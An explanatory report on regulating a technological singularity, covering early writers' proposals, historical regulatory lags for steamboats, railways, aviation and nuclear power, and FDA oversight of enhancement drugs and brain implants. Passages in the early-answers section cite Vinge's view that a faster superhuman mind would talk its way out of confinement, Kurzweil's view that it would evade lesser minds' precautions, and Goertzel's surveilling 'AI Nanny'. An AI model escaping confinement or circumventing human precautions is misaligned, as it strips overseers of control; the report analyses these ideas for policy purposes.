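# How governments would regulate a technological singularity

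## What the question means and the first answers to it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which minds greater than human ones drive technical change too fast for people to foresee or steer. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas and treated superhuman intelligence as the defining feature of the singularity. He wrote that he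 would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Modern states regulate medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors through specialised agencies. Would they do the same for machines or people with greater-than-human intelligence? Writers have offered answers to this question since Vinge's paper, and their answers depend a good deal on how they interpreted its terms.

### The terms

A singularity would be hard to write laws about because nobody could date it in advance. People who work on AI policy more often speak of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky meant it to be more inclusive than other terms, so it covers any kind of system with a large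 enough effect on society. The threshold is still vague. Karnofsky's examples include systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found it far from obvious when such advances would amount to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. An agency whose authority began at that threshold might not learn that it had jurisdiction until years later.

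Superintelligence, by contrast, refers to a capability. A superintelligent system far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bills and statutes define the word in their own ways, and the White House has used "super intelligence" officially. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. It may last days or many years, and a legislature that needs two years to pass a bill could act during a slow takeoff but hardly during a fast one.

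In 2026 several heads of AI companies began to describe the singularity as already happening. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* lists their statements in order. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. In July Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials in October that convincing evidence had appeared that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already objected that summer, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that people making such claims never defined the term and that humans could still shut the systems off if they chose to. Clark's evidence concerned the speed of discovery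 and Marcus's objection concerned control, so they were partly addressing different questions. A singularity in the sense used here requires both that speed and a loss of control.

### Machines and altered humans

Vinge listed four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: a computer, a large network together with its users, a close link between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the human brain. For a regulator, the important division is between machines and altered humans. Human enhancement uses drugs, implants, genetic methods or other technology to raise human abilities above the normal range, rather than to treat disease.

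Enhancing drugs and brain implants usually reach the public through medicine, where officials already require evidence before a product goes on sale. The ethicist Jonathan Moreno described a regulatory gap in *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, an essay on the website of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. A scientist who wanted to put human neurons into a primate embryo faced a great deal of regulation, because the result might be a "smart" animal, while an engineer whose work might lead to the singularity faced none. Governments have since passed laws on AI, narrowing the gap, but medical regulation is still many decades older.

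The medical route also has difficulties. Vinge pointed out that a slow link between brain and computer, perhaps 100 bits per second, would greatly help stroke patients. A faster version might raise a healthy person's abilities, so an agency that approves the treatment must also decide what to do about enhancement. Much of what Vinge called intelligence amplification is not medical. He included every improvement in people's access to information, though the developers often do not recognise their work as enhancement. An agency also cannot recall an altered person as it would a faulty product. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he gave up that hope, partly because a reader of his draft warned that amplifying a few individuals would create a sinister elite. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a new agency because he worried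 about altered humans.

### What a regulator is and does

A regulator is a public body that holds people or companies to rules, which it may write itself or take from the legislature. Under licensing, a company needs official permission before it can carry out an activity or sell a product. If companies wait for official consent even though no law requires it, this is called de facto licensing. Inspectors visit premises and examine records. Auditors, who often come from outside the government, check whether a company follows the rules or keeps its own promises. Under a duty to report incidents, companies must tell the regulator about accidents and near misses, while there may still be time to prevent the next one. Penalties for breaking these requirements range from a fine to the loss of a licence.

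Few regulators have all of these tools. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that many regulators authorise companies, set prices, make final decisions in disputes and enforce industry standards, but only a minority issue such standards independently. Van Langen, Prieto and Danitz used a 2023 survey to compare the independence, accountability and scope of action of 149 economic regulators in 42 countries, covering energy, communications, rail, air and water. These three measures also suit an AI regulator. An agency with wide powers and no independence may end up serving the industry it oversees, which is called regulatory capture.

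Governments worried about a technology often begin with something weaker than a regulator. A task force is a temporary group that studies a problem and writes recommendations. A testing institute has laboratories and permanent staff. Several governments run AI safety and security institutes, which test and study AI models but usually have no power to block them. A dedicated agency is a public body that mainly oversees one technology. Its powers may be strong or weak, and it may also be responsible for promoting the technology. This report uses the term "independent safety regulator" only for a dedicated agency that has binding powers and is separate from any body responsible for promotion.

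A body's powers and how long it lasts also depend on whether a statute or an executive order created it. A legislature can pass a statute that gives an agency a budget and the power to fine private companies, and the statute stands until the legislature repeals it. In the United States, the president can act faster by issuing an executive order, which is an instruction to the executive branch. But an order can confer only powers that the constitution or an existing statute already supplies, and the next president can revoke it, which can close an office it created even after years of useful work.

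### Whether, when and in what form

The prediction that governments will regulate a singularity combines three separate claims, about whether a regulator will appear, when it will appear, and what powers it will have. A person could be right about one and wrong about the next. A government might found an agency only after a fast takeoff, or it might found one in time but let it do nothing except publish reports.

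The usual measure of timing is regulatory lag, the time from a technology's first demonstration to the first binding rule aimed at it. It consists of recognition lag, from the demonstration to the first official notice, and response lag, from that notice to the first binding rule. Clark's October lecture dealt with response lag, as his audience had plainly noticed AI by then and the doubt was about how long they would take to act. According to the news agency Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), he said that the world needed "unusual and serious rules" and that policymakers had a shrinking window in which to make them.

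### The first answers

Vinge thought that law could not stop the singularity. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

This is an argument against bans, and it leaves room for an agency that licenses the work. But a related argument of Vinge's also counts against such an agency. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He also thought physical confinement would fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. The decisive breakthrough, in his view,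 would probably surprise even the researchers who made it, which leaves little hope for an agency that waits for a first accident. Still, he wrote that people were the initiators and could set the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

The argument from competition is strong, but Vinge offered no case in which governments had tried to hold back a technology and failed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, feared that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. He considered defensive shields but judged them either unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development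 of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent for governments holding back a technology, Joy cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which was followed by the conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

Joy knew that inspection would be the hard part. Nuclear work had divided fairly well into civil and military uses, and instruments could detect radioactivity. The newer technologies did not divide so well, and companies everywhere would pursue them for profit. Enforcement would therefore need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering cyberspace as well as laboratories, and it would need engineers willing to report their own employers. The precedent is weaker than Joy allowed, because the biological weapons convention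 has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. The case does show that a government will sometimes give up a weapon it has little use for, but AI is useful to nearly everyone.

Replies came within months. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's idea unrealistic, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), held that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Kurzweil gave a fuller argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt progress on every front, and that even this would probably drive the work underground, where the more destructive uses would thrive. He argued that giving up a single field such as nanotechnology would also fail, because thousands of separate projects lead to it. He favoured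 "fine-grained relinquishment", which in practice meant safety regulation. His examples were a rule against machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and the ten-month pause in gene-splicing in the 1970s, which ended when biologists agreed on guidelines.

Kurzweil wanted regulatory oversight, but he also wanted regulators to move faster. He complained that new health technologies waited five to ten years for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and that officials gave very little weight to the people who died in the meantime. He took some comfort from the fact that the software industry had contained computer viruses with almost no regulation.

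Kurzweil, the most optimistic of the early writers, was more or less confident that ordinary regulators could cope with biotechnology and nanotechnology, but expressly not with AI of human level and above. He wrote that his measures would be inadequate there because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the precautions of a lesser one. He had no regulatory plan for such AI, the technology at the centre of the question. Instead, he trusted in an open market, in which each small step has to win acceptance, and hoped that machines that grow out of human society would carry its values. He conceded that this was vague.

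In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel started from that weakness. He thought regulatory agencies were slow and unsophisticated, and could not enforce even fine-grained limits while the means of destruction grew cheaper every year. He had no more faith in Joy's remedy, because he expected that if the United States stopped work on AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than do the same. He suggested building an "AI Nanny", an overseer about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a great many robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. His journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*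 (2012), also considered a version that would prevent the singularity permanently.

There are two serious objections. *Nanny AI* summarises a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who replied that building a safe overseer would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence, so it would gain little time. Goertzel disagreed, arguing that a machine that hardly modifies itself can keep its goals far more easily than one that repeatedly rewrites itself. The political objection seems harder to answer. Goertzel granted that installing the overseer would take either a seizure of power by one party or closer cooperation between the great powers than exists today. He expected that cooperation to come once leaders saw the risks. But governments that could agree to let a machine police the world could presumably agree on an inspectorate, and the case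 for the machine assumed that they would be too slow to do that.

Moreno proposed much less in his essay, which first ran in The Regulatory Review as part of a series on American health care. He suggested that industry standards might require companies to assess the implications before they took critical steps, much as reviewers examine a clinical trial before anyone receives the drug. He then asked whether an agency like the US Consumer Product Safety Commission should verify that companies met the standards. That commission does much of its work after a product is on sale, and its best-known remedy is the recall. Moreno observed that a recall might no longer matter once a singularity had arrived. The assessment would have to come first, and someone would have to know which steps were critical. Moreno expected people to keep arguing about whether a machine with general intelligence had emerged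 even after one had.

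## How long earlier technologies waited for a regulator

Several of the early writers assumed that regulators are slow, an assumption that can be tested against the history of older technologies. The US Congress passed a law on atomic energy less than four years after the first nuclear reactor ran, but it didn't pass a general law on car safety until 73 years after the Duryea brothers' petrol car. The length of the wait also depends on which event counts as the start of regulation, since a binding rule can come decades before a specialised agency, and an agency can spend decades promoting an industry while also policing it.

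### Six technologies in the United States

The table gives dates for six technologies in the United States, so that the same constitution applies to all of them. The figures in brackets are the years since an early working demonstration there. Laws about a single part or a single kind of cargo do not count as a first rule.

| Technology | First demonstration | First binding national rule | First dedicated agency | First independent safety regulator |
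|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1787, John Fitch's boat on the Delaware | 1838, inspection of hulls and boilers (51) | 1852, federal inspectors under a national board (65) | 1852, the same inspectors (65) |
| Railways | 1825, John Stevens's locomotive at Hoboken | 1887, Interstate Commerce Act, on rates (62) | 1887, Interstate Commerce Commission (62) | 1893, the same commission, after a law on brakes and couplers (68) |
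| Telephone | 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone | 1910, Mann-Elkins Act, on rates (34) | 1934, Federal Communications Commission (58) | None; the law dealt mainly with prices and service |
| Cars | 1893, the Duryea brothers' car | 1966, National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (73) | 1966, National Traffic Safety Agency (73) | 1966, the same agency (73) |
| Aviation | 1903, the Wright brothers' flight | 1926, Air Commerce Act (23) | 1926, Aeronautics Branch of the Commerce Department (23) | 1996 at the earliest, when Congress ended the regulator's duty to promote flying (93) |
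| Nuclear power | 1942, the first reactor, in Chicago | 1946, Atomic Energy Act (4) | 1946, Atomic Energy Commission (4) | 1975, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (33) |

The median wait is about 42 years for a first rule, 60 for a dedicated agency, and 68 for an independent safety regulator, excluding the telephone, which never had one. First rules came sooner for most of the newer technologies, though cars are a large exception. The last column shows no such trend, and its longest wait is for aviation.

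The Federal Communications Commission was founded 58 years after the telephone was invented, but other bodies had regulated telephones before then. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 put interstate telephone rates under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had set up for the railways and which gave telephones little attention. State commissions were meanwhile setting local rates, and in August 1918 the Post Office took over the telephone system for a year as a wartime measure.

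Moving the starting date changes the figures just as much. Fitch's steamboat company failed, and steamboats became a lasting business only with Robert Fulton's service on the Hudson in 1807. Counting from Fulton cuts the wait for a first rule from 51 years to 31. It also seems fairer to Congress, which had hardly any steamboats to regulate in the 1790s. A lag measured from the first demonstration includes years when the technology was too rare to matter, and those years are little evidence of how fast officials work. Officials would notice a technology much sooner if it spread in months.

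The wait also varied by country. Britain's first intercity steam railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and a locomotive killed a member of parliament on the opening day. Parliament created a railway inspectorate in 1840 and two years later let the government postpone the opening of an unsafe line. The United States took about half a century longer to give any federal body a say in railway safety. Old laws written in general terms can cover a new machine from its first day, whether or not they suit it. When cars arrived in Britain, they came under an 1865 act written for steam engines on roads. It set a speed limit of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a man to walk ahead with a red flag. The speed limits applied to early motorists, and much of the old law stayed in force until 1896.

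### Aviation

For ten years after the Wright brothers' first flight, an agency would have had little to do, since most American aircraft belonged to inventors, exhibition pilots or the army. In February 1918 a presidential proclamation required civilian fliers to hold a licence as a wartime security measure. In 1919 President Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots, inspect aircraft and supervise the use of airfields, but Congress took no action, according to ATC History's *FAA History*. If Wilson's proposal counts as the first official recognition that civil aviation needed regulation, the 23 years from the first flight to the Air Commerce Act consist of 16 years of recognition lag and 7 of response lag.

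During those seven years, the industry began asking for rules. Cheap aircraft left over from the war had allowed stunt pilots to set up business across the country, and their crashes frightened customers. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, aviation leaders believed that flying could not fulfil its commercial promise until the federal government improved and maintained safety standards. President Coolidge appointed a board to study the matter. It favoured regulation, and he signed the act on May 20, 1926.

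William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had learned to fly during the war, was the bill's main author and then ran the office it created. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the office made its first official inspection of an aircraft in early December and issued its first regulations on the last day of the year, seven months after the act. Aircraft in interstate commerce now needed a licence and an identification number, and pilots and mechanics needed licences too. Anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine. Owners, pilots and mechanics who applied by the spring of 1927 could carry on as before until July while the office processed their applications.

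The Aeronautics Branch was a dedicated agency, but Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted existing parts of the department to do most of the work. Only two of the branch's five main units were structurally part of it, according to the FAA. The airways unit belonged to the Bureau of Lighthouses, which had experience with beacons, and the research unit belonged to the Bureau of Standards. A government can set up an agency quickly this way if it already employs people with related skills.

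The act also required the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce, so one department had to both enforce safety and help the industry grow. MacCracken also had personal ties to the industry. In 1930, some months after he had returned to private practice, the Postmaster General asked him to chair meetings with the large airlines about who should get the airmail routes. Most of the contracts went to three companies, and smaller operators complained. MacCracken later refused to testify about the meetings, and Congress held him in contempt. These events show that the government drew its first regulator from a small circle, though they don't prove that he had been lax about safety while in office.

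The US government reorganised the work repeatedly. In 1935 an airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, and the Senate investigated the bureau responsible for air safety. In 1938 Congress moved the regulation of civil aviation from the Commerce Department to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority, which could also regulate fares and routes. Two years later President Roosevelt split the authority in two and put both halves back in the department, though the half that wrote safety rules and investigated accidents did not answer to the secretary. In 1958, after several midair collisions and with jet airliners about to enter service, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

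US federal officials began licensing pilots in 1927, and by 1938, 35 years after the first flight, aviation had a federal authority independent of any department. Counting from the FAA's founding in 1958 gives a lag of 55 years but leaves out this earlier regulation. The 1958 law made the FAA responsible for encouraging civil aviation as well as for safety. In 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board, which could criticise the FAA, took over accident investigation. Congress removed promotion from the FAA's main duties only in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. The agency kept a general duty to encourage the development of aviation.

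American airline travel had become very safe long before 1996, so a regulator that also promotes its industry does not always fail. Making flying safer mostly helped the airlines too, because frightened passengers fly less, and the airlines had asked for regulation for that reason. Whether AI companies have the same motive depends on the harm in question. A company loses customers if its product injures them, but a catastrophe that has never happened does not reduce its sales.

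### Nuclear power

Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago on December 2, 1942. There was no recognition lag, because the government was paying for the experiment. President Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him in a letter that a chain reaction might make a new kind of bomb possible. By 1942 the army was in charge of the work.

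The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 settled an argument over whether soldiers or civilians should run the bomb factories and laboratories the army had built. It gave them to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian body of five members. With narrow exceptions, private companies could not own reactors or the material that fuelled them. The law therefore mainly decided how the state would manage its own property and keep its secrets. Proposals to put atomic energy under an international body came to nothing. The remarkably short lag of four years measures how fast a government can organise something it already owns.

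A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, allowed companies to own reactors under licence, so the licensing system existed before the private nuclear industry did. But the commission that issued the licences also had to help start the industry, and the two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's own committee of reactor experts advised that it lacked the evidence to call a fast reactor planned near Detroit safe. The commission granted a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the remaining questions could wait until the operating licence. Trade unions sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

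Disputes of this kind, and later ones about emergency cooling systems and environmental reviews, weakened confidence in the commission. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving research and promotion to one new agency and licensing to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Nuclear power got a regulator separate from its promoter about 33 years after the first reactor, and for most of that time the old commission had done both jobs.

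The new commission turned out to have real force, which suggests that a regulator can be strong even if it arrives late. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses nuclear power to argue that heavy regulation can halt one technology while the rest of society moves on. Plants already under construction in 1978, three years after the commission's creation, did open, but no reactor begun after that year produced power until 2023. Regulation was only part of the reason. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, interest rates rose, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned many people against the industry.

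The four-year figure is a flawed guide to AI because private companies build the leading AI systems, sell them widely and employ most of the people who understand them. In that respect AI is more like the other five technologies than the reactor of 1942. The nuclear precedent would become more relevant if a government took over the most advanced projects.

### What moved Congress to act

Boiler explosions led Congress to regulate steamboats. After the boiler of the *Aetna* burst in New York harbour in 1824, the House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure steamboats, but no law followed. The Treasury later paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate why boilers exploded. In the spring and early summer of 1838, explosions on the *Moselle* and the *Pulaski* together killed well over a hundred people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

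The 1838 steamboat law did little good. Local judges chose the inspectors, boat owners paid them for each visit, and the law set no standard for boiler safety. After another run of disasters killed several hundred people in 1851 and 1852, Congress required pressure tests, limited working pressure, made engineers and pilots obtain federal licences, and appointed supervising inspectors who could write common rules. Substantive regulation therefore came fourteen years after the first law, a delay that a list of first rules would not show.

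The drug law of 1938 also followed a disaster. In the autumn of 1937 a company in Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the mixture. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because the label called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. By the following June manufacturers had to show the agency evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The deaths won the votes for a reform bill that officials had already written and that had been before Congress since 1933. Because the bill and the agency already existed, Congress could act within about eight months.

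The first pressure to regulate railways came from customers. Farmers and merchants complained for years about rates, and several states passed laws on them. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed their borders, which left those rates unregulated. The Interstate Commerce Act became law in February 1887. Worker safety rules took longer, although railway workers were losing fingers and lives every week coupling wagons by hand. Congress limited how long railways could confine cattle without food and water in 1873, but it did not require automatic couplers to protect workers until 1893.

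Governments regulated telephones more because one company was powerful than because the technology was dangerous. American Telephone and Telegraph was buying up its rivals, and its president, Theodore Vail, came to accept public control of rates, hoping that regulators would tolerate a monopoly. He wanted to protect the company from competition and antitrust action, whereas the airlines that asked for regulation in the 1920s wanted passengers to trust them.

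By the mid-1930s, car crashes were killing more than 30,000 Americans a year, but Congress did not pass a general car safety law until 1966. The deaths came one or two at a time, with no single disaster like the explosion of the steamboat *Moselle*, and most people blamed bad drivers. States registered cars and licensed motorists. Congress put interstate lorries and buses under federal rules in 1935 and passed narrow laws on brake fluid and seat belts in the early 1960s. The 1966 law followed Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which blamed the design of the cars, and the discovery that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate Nader. The car would be a worrying precedent for AI if AI also caused many small, scattered harms that could each plausibly be blamed on a person.

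### Hacking, fast trading and self-driving cars

*Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, written in June 2013 and later posted on a forum whose readers discuss AI, tries to measure lags for more recent technologies. The notes distinguish regulatory lag from regulatory delay, the time a workable technology spends waiting for permission. They criticize economists for mostly studying industries that were already heavily regulated. One such study, of car insurance, found that prices took 21 months to change in regulated states and 11 in unregulated ones. The notes' own rough estimates of the lag for new technologies are about 30 years for computer hacking, more than 5 for high-frequency trading and more than 6 for self-driving cars.

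The hacking estimate starts in the mid-1960s, when hobbyists learned to make free calls by imitating the tones that controlled the telephone network. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about 20 years later, in 1986, and the Secret Service began its first large crackdown, Operation Sundevil, around 1990. The 30-year estimate therefore needs a later end point, such as when courts began to punish hackers with any regularity. Measuring the time to regular enforcement is reasonable, since a rule that nobody enforces controls very little, but it differs from measuring the time to a first rule.

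High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, became possible in 1998 and grew rapidly from 2005. Eight years later, according to the notes, the United States had no legislation on it and was unlikely to pass any soon, because Wall Street and the City of London were lobbying hard. In Britain, exchanges and their hired lobbyists had met members of the European Parliament at least 49 times about one bill. The bill passed, but without its proposal to keep every order open for at least half a second. Since January 2018, firms that trade this way in the European Union have needed authorisation and have had to test their algorithms. Europe therefore took 20 years to regulate the practice, counting from 1998, or 13 years counting from 2005.

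In the notes, the wait for self-driving cars runs from 2005, when several driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by an American military research agency, to 2011, when Nevada passed the first state law. Google had asked for that law, which required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing and licensing the cars but left largely open who would pay for a crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had concluded that automated cars were probably legal across the country even without such a law. Google wanted certainty, so the six years were as much a wait for official acceptance as for restrictions. The first binding federal order aimed at automated driving, which required companies to report crashes, came in 2021, ten years after Nevada's law.

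The 2013 notes infer from these cases that an AI takeoff could last five years or more without any meaningful political control, because political systems respond on the timescale of elections. Such a takeoff would in effect be fast, however gradual it looked to engineers. This would be most likely if the AI avoided obvious mistakes. That condition is important because mistakes led to the steamboat and drug laws. The argument usefully defines speed relative to the people who have to react. Two of its three estimates of regulatory delay were minimums, since the regulation in those cases had not yet arrived in 2013.

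The argument is weaker as a prediction. Few officials in any of the three cases believed that the technology might end in catastrophe, so the cases do not show what a frightened government would do. A five-year takeoff would also give officials five years of increasingly strange events to react to, whereas most voters did not notice high-frequency trading until a crash. The estimates make it plausible that a legislature starting from nothing would need more than five years, but they do not make it likely that nothing would happen in that time.

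### Disputed dates and missing cases

Readers of the notes raised objections that apply to any list of this kind. One added aviation, noting that Britain brought in regulation in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1921, and that a lag of 17 to 23 years seemed a decent estimate for flight. That range is open to argument, because Britain's Aerial Navigation Act of 1911, passed eight years after the Wright brothers' flight, already let the government forbid flying over places where it would endanger the public.

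Another reader thought that the world now moves faster and doubted that consumer drones would take 20 years to be regulated. The dates seem to support this. Cheap camera drones went on mass sale around 2013, and the FAA made owners register them in December 2015 and issued rules for commercial flights the next year. But someone replied that the count should start with the first major military use of drones, or when a civilian could first buy one capable of carrying a small bomb. The lag would then be well over ten years. They reasoned that the exercise is meant to show how governments cope with new threats, and that a threat begins when someone could carry it out, regardless of sales. This seems the right principle for dangerous AI capabilities, though it makes the starting date harder to establish, since nobody announces when an attack becomes possible.

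The last objection was that hacking, fast trading and driverless cars never endangered the state or general social stability. The state gradually extended its control over them, either out of habit or because established companies wanted barriers against newcomers. The only recent technology that had seriously threatened political power, in this reader's opinion, was the internet, and governments were still trying to master it. If that is right, slow responses to minor nuisances are little guide to how a government would treat a rival to its authority. The atomic bomb fits the argument well, as the American government took control of it before it existed. The internet fits less well, since the threat was supposedly serious and the response slow. The objection also offers little comfort to anyone hoping for a safety regulator, because a state that acts to protect its power may seize a technology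 without making it safer.

The nine cases in the table are a small sample and not a random one. Writers choose technologies such as steamboats and aeroplanes because they became important and their regulation left a clear record. The table leaves out technologies that still have no regulator, arguably including general-purpose software, and this makes governments look quicker than they are. It also leaves out test-tube fertilisation and recombinant DNA, which belong to the history of medicine. Including cases like these would make governments look quicker, since the gene-splicing guidelines that Kurzweil cited came within a few years of the first experiments. Because the table includes only technologies that eventually got a regulator, the lags can suggest when one might appear, if one does, but not how likely that is.

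### When the agency already exists

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by as much as 9.16 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes, in what traders call the flash crash. The exchanges had rules for halting the whole market, but only if the index fell by at least 10 per cent, so the market-wide halt was not triggered. Five weeks later, on June 10, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved new rules. These rules, detailed in a 2010 article quoted in the 2013 notes, required exchanges to stop trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes.

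The commission could act so quickly because it already had the staff, the legal power to act without a new law from Congress, and a working relationship with the exchanges, which had proposed the rules themselves. It started with a trial period, due to end in December, so that it could correct mistakes. In November 2010 it went further and barred brokers from giving traders direct access to the market without checks on their orders. The SEC itself had opened only in 1934, nearly five years after the Wall Street crash of 1929.

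The five-week response and the estimate of more than five years for the same technology measure different things. The trading halts contained one symptom of fast trading but did not restrict the practice itself. They covered only the shares in certain large indexes and a selection of related products, so people could still trade some products based on a share after trading in the share had stopped. The commission moved slowly on the deeper questions. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had been urging it to take the dangers of fast trading seriously since about the time of the crash, and in the autumn of 2012 the commission was preparing for its eighth public forum in two years on how the markets worked.

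The commission also lacked the means to see what traders were doing. Critics said in 2012 that the industry was much better than the commission at reconstructing events and looking for weaknesses. That year the commission ordered the exchanges to build a single system to record every order from start to finish, but it did not begin collecting data until 2020. Getting a full record of trades took the commission ten years, compared with five weeks to make the exchanges pause trading.

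## How human enhancement technologies have been regulated

Most enhancement technologies begin as treatments, so their makers have to deal early with an existing agency, as high-frequency traders did after the flash crash. But medical regulators decide only whether a product is safe and works for a stated purpose, not whether healthy people should use it to become smarter or stronger.

### Regulation by intended use

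In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies a product by its intended use, which it infers largely from the maker's labels and advertisements. A product counts as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. The second criterion is broad enough to cover an implant meant only to improve a healthy person's memory. The FDA therefore has jurisdiction over many enhancements, including breast implants, which many women choose even though they are not ill. But the FDA weighs benefits against risks for the intended use, and brain surgery is much easier to justify for a paralysed patient than for a healthy person, so companies have a strong reason to start with patients.

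*Human biomedicine and the problem of governance* (Fukuyama, 2005) described two limits on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency can judge products only on safety and efficacy, so it cannot refuse one on ethical grounds, and it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Once a drug is on sale, doctors can usually prescribe it for purposes the FDA never reviewed, a practice called off-label use. The FDA approved modafinil in 1998 to keep people with narcolepsy awake, and some healthy students now take it to study for longer.

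The line between treatment and enhancement can move, as it did for growth hormone. In 1990 Congress made it a crime to distribute the hormone for anything except a disease or other recognised medical condition for which the health secretary had authorised it, which came close to a direct ban on one kind of enhancement. But in 2003 the FDA approved the hormone for very short children who had no hormone deficiency, roughly the shortest 1 per cent, so their parents could legally buy it to make them taller. The change came from evidence submitted by a manufacturer, not from a new view of enhancement in Congress. The FDA could consider only whether the drug was safe and worked in this new group.

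### A brain implant, step by step

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine. A company that has built an implanted one can ask the FDA for comments before it submits a formal application. The FDA (2021) explained in a webinar that it typically uses these early exchanges to review the trial plan, and reviews the data after the company formally applies. The company then needs an investigational device exemption, which allows doctors to use an unapproved device in a clinical study. An ethics board must also approve the study.

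The FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) recommends laboratory tests and study designs for small feasibility trials and then larger pivotal trials. Its advice is not binding, and it concerns patients rather than healthy people. A company could apply to test an implant in healthy volunteers, but it would have to persuade the agency and the ethics board that some benefit justified opening a healthy person's skull. Elon Musk's company Neuralink hopes eventually to enhance healthy people, but it chose paralysed volunteers. It received permission for a trial in May 2023, operated on its first volunteer in January 2024 and had given implants to twelve people by September 2025.

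After the trials, a permanent brain implant will usually need premarket approval, for which the company must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. The FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* describes an easier route, a humanitarian exemption for devices that treat or diagnose conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people in the country a year. The company does not have to prove that such a device is effective, but it cannot use the exemption to sell enhancement, because the device must be for a disease or condition. A device that closely resembles one already on the market can get a quicker clearance. Precision Neuroscience obtained one in April 2025 for a thin film of electrodes that surgeons may leave on the brain for up to 30 days.

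FDA approval of a medical device restricts how the manufacturer may advertise it more than how surgeons may use it. If the FDA approves an implant for paralysis, the manufacturer cannot promote it to healthy people, but a surgeon could in principle give it to one. The likely obstacles are lawsuits, hospital rules and the price, since no insurer would pay. Since December 2022 the FDA has been able to ban a device for one use while leaving other uses legal. To do so, it must show that the use is deceptive or poses an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury, so it could not ban an enhancement that was safe and honestly marketed.

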